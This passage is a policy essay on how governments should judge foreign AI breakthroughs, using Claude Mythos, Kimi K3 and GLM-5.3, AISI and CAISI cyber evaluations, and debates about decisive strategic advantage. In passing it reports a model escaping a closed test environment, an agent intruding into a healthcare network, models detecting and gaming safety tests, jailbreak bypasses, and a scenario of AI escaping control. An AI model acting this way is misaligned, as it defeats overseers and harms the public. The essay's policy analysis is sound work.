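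The early months of 2023 look more like a commercial scramble. Companies were already competing when the Politburo mentioned general AI, and most of the help from Beijing's city government came later. But the city had begun planning support by February, so officials were not far behind. Companies may also have moved quickly because they expected the state to favour domestic chatbots over ChatGPT, which it did not want people to use.

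Regulators also moved early, publishing the draft rules more than two weeks before the Politburo's sentence. They already had rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated images, voices and text, and had first drafted the deep synthesis rules in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. China would probably have regulated chatbots anyway, and ChatGPT mostly affected the timing. Regulators softened their draft within months, after companies objected, which suggests that political control was not their only priority.

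The commercial account is the most convincing for 2023. State leadership became more important later, especially in chips, where a single company can't easily replace a foreign supply chain and has little reason to use worse domestic chips while it can still get Nvidia's.

Whichever account is right, China mobilised without a declaration, as the United States had done for science and education after Sputnik. Subsidies, shared computing and public data need budgets and cooperative officials, and emergency powers would have added little. The case is weaker evidence that coercive measures don't require a declaration, because the Chinese authorities can tell Tencent to remove a service, or have a foreign website blocked, under their ordinary powers. An American president has fewer ordinary powers of this kind and would be more likely to need a declaration to do the same.

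## Is a foreign model that can attack computer networks a different case?

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and use them to break into computer networks. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because it feared that criminals would misuse it. For every country except the United States, Mythos was a foreign breakthrough, and it alarmed Japan, a close American ally, as well as China. Unlike R1, Mythos could help someone do serious damage to a country, however advanced that country's own AI was.

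### What Mythos could do

According to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), part of a Japanese financial group, Anthropic held Mythos back partly because the model had found an unknown flaw in Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and had hacked its way out of a closed test environment. Independent tests were important because a company can benefit from frightening descriptions of its own product. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first results the same month.

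AISI began with exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack on a company combines many. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Long attacks are hard because errors accumulate. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps about 3% of the time (0.9^32). At 96% per step, it would finish about 27% of the time. Real models can retry, so this is only an illustration,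 but it suggests that a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of finishing.

AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table combines the two reports, and its average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, a technology news site that covered AISI's first test of that model. "Cooling Tower" is a second simulated network, modelled on an industrial control system.

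| Model | Completed the 32-step attack | Average steps | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About 22 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Shown only on a chart | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model with a true success rate of 45% would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding three times or fewer, and about the same chance of succeeding six times or more. The newer Mythos was still probably better than the older one, because it also completed a network that no model had completed before.

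Some people concluded from GPT-5.5's similar scores that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes part of the disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos, which was very close to GPT-5.5. It considers the April version much better at developing exploits, which use software flaws to break into systems, but many of the tests were too easy to show the difference. Either way, a second American company had built something comparable within weeks, so foreign governments could not treat Mythos as a one-off.

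### What a simulation does not show

AISI's simulated networks were small and poorly protected, with nobody defending them, and Mythos started with access to them. A real company may have staff watching for intruders and software that blocks suspicious activity, whereas the simulation didn't penalize Mythos for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

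The results therefore don't show that Mythos could shut down a national power grid. They are still worrying, because many clinics, town councils and small suppliers have networks more like the simulated one than like a large bank's.

The trend may matter more than any single score. AISI also measures the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the task would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is roughly a sixfold increase each year, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. But AISI had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer measure how far above the trend they were.

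### China's security minister names two American models

Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, published an article on AI on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. His ministry is responsible for foreign intelligence and the secret police. A long extract in the original Chinese appears in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

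Chen listed six risks:

1. Hostile forces could use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which he called a direct threat to China's political system.
2. AI was transforming attacks on computer networks.
3. Foreign spies could collect secrets more easily, and Chinese users were leaking data by typing it into foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries were using export controls, industry standards and closed models to monopolise the technology.
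5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions could amplify prejudice and make it unclear who was responsible for mistakes.
6. AI was changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Under the second risk, he cited Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, as signs that AI had made it much faster to find flaws and write malicious software. He described a new phase of "AI versus AI". He wrote that some countries and organisations could now carry out complex attacks cheaply, and that this put China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk. The Chinese term includes the systems that run power, transport and banking.

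Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*) and gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He also left out China's own hacking. Leaked documents mentioned by Martin appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on infrastructure in neighbouring countries, so those countries could issue much the same warning about China.

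The Chinese intelligence chief's list of AI dangers mixes direct harm with the risk of falling behind. An attack on a power station would hurt China even if Chinese companies made the best AI in the world, while his complaint about export controls is mostly about China's position relative to the United States. The danger he put first, political rumours, doesn't require an advanced model. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, describes him as seeing AI's risks mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and rivalry.

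### Self-reliance instead of a slowdown

The day before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. Chen did not mention Amodei's call. He also did not ask Chinese companies to slow down, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites the Financial Times.

Chen did write about self-reliance, in a passage summarising Xi Jinping's instructions on AI. In Cowhig's translation (2026), China is to make full use of its ability to mobilise resources nationwide and adhere to "self-reliance and self-strengthening". Xi had said nearly the same in April 2025, a year before Mythos, so this part of the article repeated established policy and was not a reaction to the American models.

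Chen's own proposals appear in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, from the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, and in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He wanted a platform for supervising AI security, earlier warnings of new risks, quicker repair of weaknesses, laws specific to AI, more research on chips and software, and more shared data and computing. A successful attack on Chinese networks could count as a "sudden incident" under the national emergency response plan, but Chen was describing a risk and proposing ordinary measures to deal with it.

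Other Chinese commentators, some with products to sell, had reacted months earlier. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, reported in April that people in the industry were calling Mythos a nuclear-grade cyber model. It predicted that Chinese security companies with their own models would benefit. In June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and offered his company's system as an alternative, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). Li Yan, who works at a Chinese state think tank and had no product to promote, also wrote about Mythos that month. In *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) worried that the breakthrough, and the power it gave to a few technology companies, could intensify geopolitical competition.

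### How did other governments react?

Japan's reaction is a useful comparison because Japan has little reason to fear an American attack. Daiwa Institute of Research reports that Japan's Liberal Democratic Party published urgent proposals on cyber defence in late April. On 24 April the finance minister met the financial regulator, the central bank, the stock exchange operator and the largest banks to discuss AI threats to the financial system. On 12 May the regulator reportedly asked financial institutions to act quickly. Japanese officials were presumably more worried about criminals or hostile states getting similar tools than about Anthropic or the US government.

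In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could change cyber attack and defence within months. The leading models were foreign to four of the five members. Britain tested the models, and its National Cyber Security Centre published advice for businesses. China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework the day after Chen's article. Martin notes that the framework lists "loss of control" as a core risk but is guidance without legal force.

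None of these steps depended on emergency powers. A finance minister can invite bankers to a meeting at any time, and regulators routinely tell banks to fix weaknesses. Still, a government somewhere could have used emergency powers over Mythos without attracting much attention.

### Why Mythos differs from R1

Most of the alarm of January 2025 would have lost its basis if an American company had matched R1's price within a month, because the worry was that China was catching up and that American companies were spending too much. Matching a model that can attack computer networks would not remove the danger in the same way. If a Chinese company had matched Mythos within a month, China's power stations would still be running the same flawed software, and one more model would be able to attack it.

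A US lead in AI doesn't remove the danger either, because people in other countries can use the better American models. Shortly before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to look for flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product.

A model can also attack a network without anyone intending harm. An OpenAI agent carried out the intrusion into Australia's healthcare system that Bernie Sanders cited in December, even though Australia was not competing with OpenAI.

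The contrast with R1 is only partial, because a cheap, capable model also lowers the cost of attacks. Officials also had security worries about R1 from the start, although these were mainly about users' data. A strong model of its own also helps a country defend itself, because the government can search its systems for flaws without asking a foreign company for permission. Chen's calls for better warning systems and for Chinese technology are therefore more consistent than they might look. But a country could get most of this benefit from access to a good model, without building the best one.

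### The case for patching

Defenders can use the same AI capabilities as attackers to find flaws first. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations, around this idea. According to IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*, Anthropic expected AI to advance substantially within months and argued that defenders needed a head start. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity* lists the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

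All the launch partners were American, but much of the world runs their software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Osaka can install the fix too. The programme did less for software that only one country uses, such as a Japanese bank's own payment system or the operating systems that China has developed to replace American ones. Access widened in May, when Anthropic began offering businesses a separate product, Claude Security, without restricting it to chosen partners, but OpenAI kept access to GPT-5.5-Cyber limited.

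AISI advised organisations to take routine precautions: installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems properly and keeping good logs. These precautions work against any attacker, whichever country's model they use, and make it less important to establish which country is ahead.

The evidence up to September 2026 fits this view fairly well. According to Martin, the number of newly reported flaws reached record levels after the Five Eyes warning, but attacks did not rise in proportion. We would expect this if defenders had benefited first. It could also mean that attackers had not yet obtained the best tools, or that victims had not yet noticed the attacks.

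Patching is a weaker defence for organisations that can't do it quickly. A hospital may have a scanner that runs on software its manufacturer no longer updates, and a power company can't restart its control systems every time a fix comes out. A published fix can also help attackers work out what the flaw was, so organisations that install it late may be worse off than before. If AI finds flaws faster than people can install the fixes, defenders could become more vulnerable even with excellent tools.

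### Who can get the model

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Mythos and GPT-5.5 private, so they still control who uses the models. Anthropic could report on the Hunan group because the group was using Claude through Anthropic's service. But this control is less reassuring to other countries, which have to trust an American company's judgement about who counts as a defender. China also has to consider that American intelligence agencies may have access, and it has no way to check.

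An open-weight model with the same abilities would help defenders everywhere, including those Anthropic would turn away, but it would also help attackers everywhere, and nobody could withdraw it. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. AISI notes that access to today's restricted capabilities may spread over time.

This puts the Chinese government in an awkward position. Chen criticised closed models, Chinese companies are among the main publishers of open-weight ones, and Chinese officials have warned the United States against banning them, according to Antena 3. But if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, anyone who wanted to attack a Chinese power station could download it.

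## How can a government tell a real breakthrough from a false alarm?

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and improved the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Four weeks earlier another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had caused similar alarm by ranking third in the world for general ability. Government testers soon found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at attacking networks, so the two releases called for different responses.

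### What outsiders know in the first days

On the first day, outsiders mostly have the developer's own test scores, which tend to overstate the model's ability. Developers choose which results to publish, and they may have trained the model on public test questions, sometimes by accident, because the questions are all over the internet. DeepSeek's published scores for its V4 Pro model in April 2026 put it level with American models about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, ran its own tests and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

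Developers often don't publish the results a security official would most want. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to the news site Arab48. For nine of those 31, the results came out at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, so these figures don't show how careful they are.

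Costs also take time to work out. A published training cost may leave out most of the research, as R1's $6 million did, and a low price to customers does not prove that a model was cheap to make. Leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Outsiders can at least measure what a model costs to use. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model, but by spring 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

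### Copying from American models

A developer can also make quick progress through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation can be legitimate, and DeepSeek used it openly to make smaller versions of R1. American companies object when rivals distill their models without permission.

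On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says the developers used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries. Those methods make distillation slow to detect. The finished model doesn't come with a list of its sources, so an American company has to find the accounts in its records and work out who was behind them.

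Distillation matters a lot if the worry is that China will overtake the United States. A company that relies on copying may struggle to get past the model it copies, and losing access to that model could slow it down. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites a crackdown on distillation as one reason Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Distillation matters much less if the worry is an attack on a hospital, because a copied ability to break into computers works as well as an original one.

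### The official evaluations

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI published its first report on them more than eight months after DeepSeek released R1, but it has become much faster since.

| Model | Released | First CAISI results | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones on almost every test |
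| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | The best Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Level with an American model from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Well behind the leading American models at network attacks |

The first evaluation compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

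By 2026 CAISI was combining its tests into one ability score, using a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the method finds the values that best fit the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance by this formula and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

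One criticism of these evaluations is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the first results as proof that "American AI dominates" in a comparison with "adversary AI". This gives other governments a reason to want their own numbers, though it doesn't make CAISI's wrong.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's figures, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of nine tests, three of them in mathematics. V4 lost by 14 to 17 percentage points on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported: hacking, abstract puzzles, and rewriting programs in other programming languages. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. But the programming test is private, which keeps the answers out of training data but stops outsiders from checking the result. The hacking score was partly an estimate from a sample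 of the tasks.

CAISI weights its five subjects equally, although a government can learn very little about danger from one of them, school-level mathematics. Since GLM-5.2, CAISI has also published separate hacking results, which are more useful for deciding whether there is an emergency.

A newer problem is that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

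### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the capability gap range from about three months to twelve, and some analysts give a percentage instead. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives that whole range, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu. Much of the disagreement comes from the method, as several evaluations of the same model, GLM-5.2, show. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index of general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general ability and hacking, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only hacking.

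| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Months behind |
|---|---|
| General ability, public index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| Hacking (CAISI) | About 4 |
| Separate hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 4 |
| General ability, partly private tests (CAISI) | About 6 |
| Attacks on simulated networks (UK AISI) | Just under 7 |

Z.ai itself made a more flattering claim than any of these. It said GLM-5.2 ranked between two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, at coding.

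Averages across many models also vary. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. Epoch AI compared open and closed models, not countries, but most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In July, AISI estimated the gap for hacking alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found a wider gap for hacking than Epoch AI had found for general ability.

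Private tests usually show a larger gap than public ones. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and some of these companies host them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

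The gap looks even smaller in percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March, based on votes by people comparing anonymous answers. Inc. Russia reported that Bloomberg Intelligence later estimated the lead at about 3% on a set of standard tests, down from 9% in May. A few percentage points can represent many months of work if most of the questions are easy for both models, but hardly any if they are not.

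A lag in months also measures only how long it took to match a past model. *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 matched an early version of OpenAI's o1 after 4.3 months, but that figure doesn't show how long DeepSeek would have needed to match whatever OpenAI had in its laboratory by then.

Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind for a year, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and better measurements can't settle the argument if no result would change anyone's mind.

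### A small gap in scores can hide a large gap in danger

Kimi K3 is the best example. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it within a week of its release, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the victim's computer, while the strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged between 28 and 29 steps.

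K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though, so it was not harmless. The institutes called the results preliminary because they had run only a few tests.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. This is plausible because American companies try to stop their models from helping with serious attacks, which would leave fewer good examples to copy. But nobody has shown that this is the reason.

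GLM-5.3 was a more serious case. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI company reported in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee concluded that a comfortable six-month lead in hacking no longer existed. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, made a month later, is for the same model. These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at exploits and weaker at other parts of an attack, but the American company also has an interest in making Chinese competitors sound dangerous.

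Either way, GLM-5.3 can do real damage. Researchers at Epoch AI had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*. Even an older model may be enough for a determined criminal. The House committee cites public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

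### A false-alarm calculation

If real dangers are rare, most early reports of danger can be false alarms, even when the reporting is fairly reliable. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, and nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose 5% of alarming foreign releases are dangerous. First reports flag 90% of the dangerous releases and 20% of the harmless ones. Independent testers then examine every flagged release. They find evidence of danger in 80% of the dangerous ones and 8% of the harmless ones, so such evidence is ten times more likely when a release is dangerous.

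| | Truly dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alarming releases | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged by first reports | 45 | 190 |
| Also confirmed by independent tests | 36 | 15 |

Of the 235 flagged releases, 45 (about 19%) are dangerous, so a government that declared an emergency after every flag would be wrong about four times out of five. Of the 51 releases that remain flagged after the independent tests, 36 (about 70%) are dangerous.

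The result depends heavily on the assumed share of alarming releases that are dangerous. If the share is only 1%, the two figures fall to about 4% and 31%. If it is 20%, they rise to about 53% and 92%. The second piece of evidence also has to be independent of the first. Ten newspapers repeating DeepSeek's own scores add almost no new information, and the same is true of a laboratory that reruns the same public tests.

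Testing has a cost, too. In this example the testers wrongly clear nine dangerous releases, on top of the five that first reports missed.

### How long can a government wait?

A week seems to be enough for a useful first answer about one kind of danger, judging by Kimi K3, and about three weeks for a fuller one, judging by GLM-5.2. *Red Lines* asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to Huxiu. Three days is probably long enough to run some existing tests, but not to investigate distillation or costs.

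In the example, acting on the first reports would cause about four false alarms for each real one. Acting early could still be right if a few weeks' delay in a real case would do more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. It therefore makes sense to take inexpensive steps immediately, such as warning hospitals and banks to install updates, and to wait for test results before doing anything expensive or hard to reverse.

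The strongest objection is that a very fast advance might not leave time for testing. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a three-week-old model could be badly out of date by the time testers finish with it. Attackers can also start using a model the day a company publishes its weights. And if a rival keeps its breakthrough secret, there is no model to test, so a government would have to rely on intelligence estimates like those that produced the missile gap.

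This is a good argument for preparing in advance but a weaker one for declaring an emergency on the first day, because a declaration can't recall published weights. Open-weight models also trail closed ones by months, which gives governments some warning. The United States is in the best position to use that warning, since most of the leading closed models are American.

Faster testing would also help, but it needs staff and money. In August 2026, three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department to complain that CAISI had no leader (Khanna 2026).

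## Which foreign advances, if any, should count as an emergency?

After testers confirm a foreign advance, a government still has to decide whether it is an emergency. The theft of a very capable model could be one, and so could a foreign system that escapes its developer's control, but falling behind usually isn't. The main objection is that a large enough lead in AI might let one country overpower all the others, so a government that waited for visible harm would act too late.

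### How a lead could become decisive

Researchers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as enough of an advantage, in technology and otherwise, "to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar, since two countries that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons still can't dominate each other while they fear retaliation. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that the leader might have to be safe from any attack. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), it would also have to be able to keep its position indefinitely.

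The best-known argument for acting early is "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected companies to build AI that could do AI research and speed up its own improvement until it became superintelligent, or far more capable than any person. Billions of copies could then work on military technology, and a century of progress might take less than a decade.

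Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expected it to work even against a nuclear power, because the leading country could find the other side's submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones and shoot down any that remained.

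If AI improved itself very quickly, he thought a few months might be enough. If AI made research ten times faster, for example, six months would bring as much progress as five years did before, so a six-month gap could separate two very different armies.

Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, but one only two months ahead would be afraid to. He expected China to become competitive by building data centres and power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American research. He didn't trust a treaty to prevent this, because either side could secretly break it and gain an unbeatable lead. On his view, a government has to act while it is still ahead, before its rival has harmed anyone.

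### A Manhattan Project for AI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and all 12 members voted for the report.

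AI, cloud and data centre companies would receive multi-year government contracts. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defence orders, which requires suppliers to fill orders for it first.

Neither Aschenbrenner's essay nor the commission's recommendation calls for a national emergency declaration. The commission wanted Congress to pass ordinary legislation, and a president can issue priority ratings under the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency.

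### What the argument assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to AGI:

1. Companies or governments can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The racing country's own security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or probably will.

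Aschenbrenner's argument depends on all four assumptions, and also on the leader keeping control of its own AI. The commission's proposal doesn't necessarily depend on the second, because getting AGI first might be worthwhile even if it didn't let anyone dominate the world. But the commission has to assume that public money and priority orders would bring AGI sooner, and that the extra speed would not make it too dangerous. The recommendation doesn't mention safety.

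A conclusion can be unlikely even when each assumption behind it is plausible. If someone gives each of the four assumptions a 60% chance and treats them as independent, all four hold only about 13% of the time (0.6^4). A 13% chance of foreign domination would still be a very good reason to prepare. It would be a weaker reason to declare an emergency, because doing so also assumes that emergency powers would help.

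Events since 2024 have matched some of Aschenbrenner's expectations better than others. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that the United States has loosened some export controls, although he expected security to tighten.

### Could one country really get that far ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. Large leads are hard to keep because a trailing country can steal the leader's model weights, train on its output or sabotage its data centres. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that AI can quickly produce military dominance. On that view, armies still need large numbers of weapons such as drones,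 and robotics has not advanced fast enough to build them quickly.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes political scientist James Fearon's argument that a nuclear power could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare people guessing what superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

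Aschenbrenner's best answer is that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could steal or copy the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast progress also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. This is a good objection to the idea that winning the race would make a country safe, but it gives countries that lose the race little reason to feel safer.

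The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is also weak. Rendall and his co-authors concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to do so. Aschenbrenner would say that this could change once Chinese leaders understood what was at stake. He may be right, but a government that declared an emergency on that basis would be responding to a decision its rival had not made.

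*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that to succeed, an American national project would have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, keep its own AI under control, prevent a power grab at home and turn its technical lead into a decisive one. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule under such a project as high. They also rate the risk of losing control as high if governments leave AI to private companies. These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour an international halt to advanced AI development.

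### A lost lead is not an attack

Unlike an attack, which harms people unless somebody stops it, a lead in AI gives a government abilities that it may never use. If a lead alone were an emergency, every country except the United States would have been in one for years, because American companies have had the best models. Some foreign governments may well see it that way. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses "trampling" for the fear that the leading country would use a decisive advantage to end another country's independence. It argues that a government with this fear might risk nuclear war to stop the leading country, even though it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage is possible.

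A government that is behind can also respond through ordinary legislation, as Congress did after Sputnik. Congress could fund the commission's programme in the same way.

An emergency should also be able to end, but the rivalry between the United States and China may last for decades. Presidents have already renewed the 2023 emergency over Chinese technology three times. Slow change gives a legislature time to pass a law, as Congress eventually did for outbound investment.

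Emergency declarations are also easy to abuse. Trump declared an emergency over long-standing trade imbalances to impose tariffs on most imports. AI companies have a reason to encourage alarm, since one that wants cheap land, fast permits or a large contract would find an emergency useful whether or not the foreign model was dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI and others have already opposed certain regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that the rules would hurt the United States in its contest with China.

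If a foreign government were about to disarm the United States with AI, the president would be right to use every lawful power available. But it would be hard to know that this was happening, since a foreign model's higher test score is hardly evidence of it.

### Preparing for a real emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses on particular dangers rather than countries' rank in AI. It uses "emergency" to mean a threat to national security that leaves little time to respond, whether or not a president declares one. It describes three scenarios in detail and presents them as plausible stories, not forecasts.

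In the first scenario, an American company builds AI that makes its research ten times faster. Its safety staff ask for a pause, but managers refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. The AI designs most of its own security, soon surpasses the best human scientists, and escapes control. In another, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons. The model's safeguards look sound, but within a few months somebody finds an inexpensive way to bypass them.

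In the scenario closest to a foreign breakthrough, an American company has built a similarly powerful model and plans to pause work for at least a few months to develop safeguards. A foreign government learns of the model and steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. It then uses the model to build stronger ones without waiting for safeguards. It could lose control of them, or keep control and use them to attack other countries.

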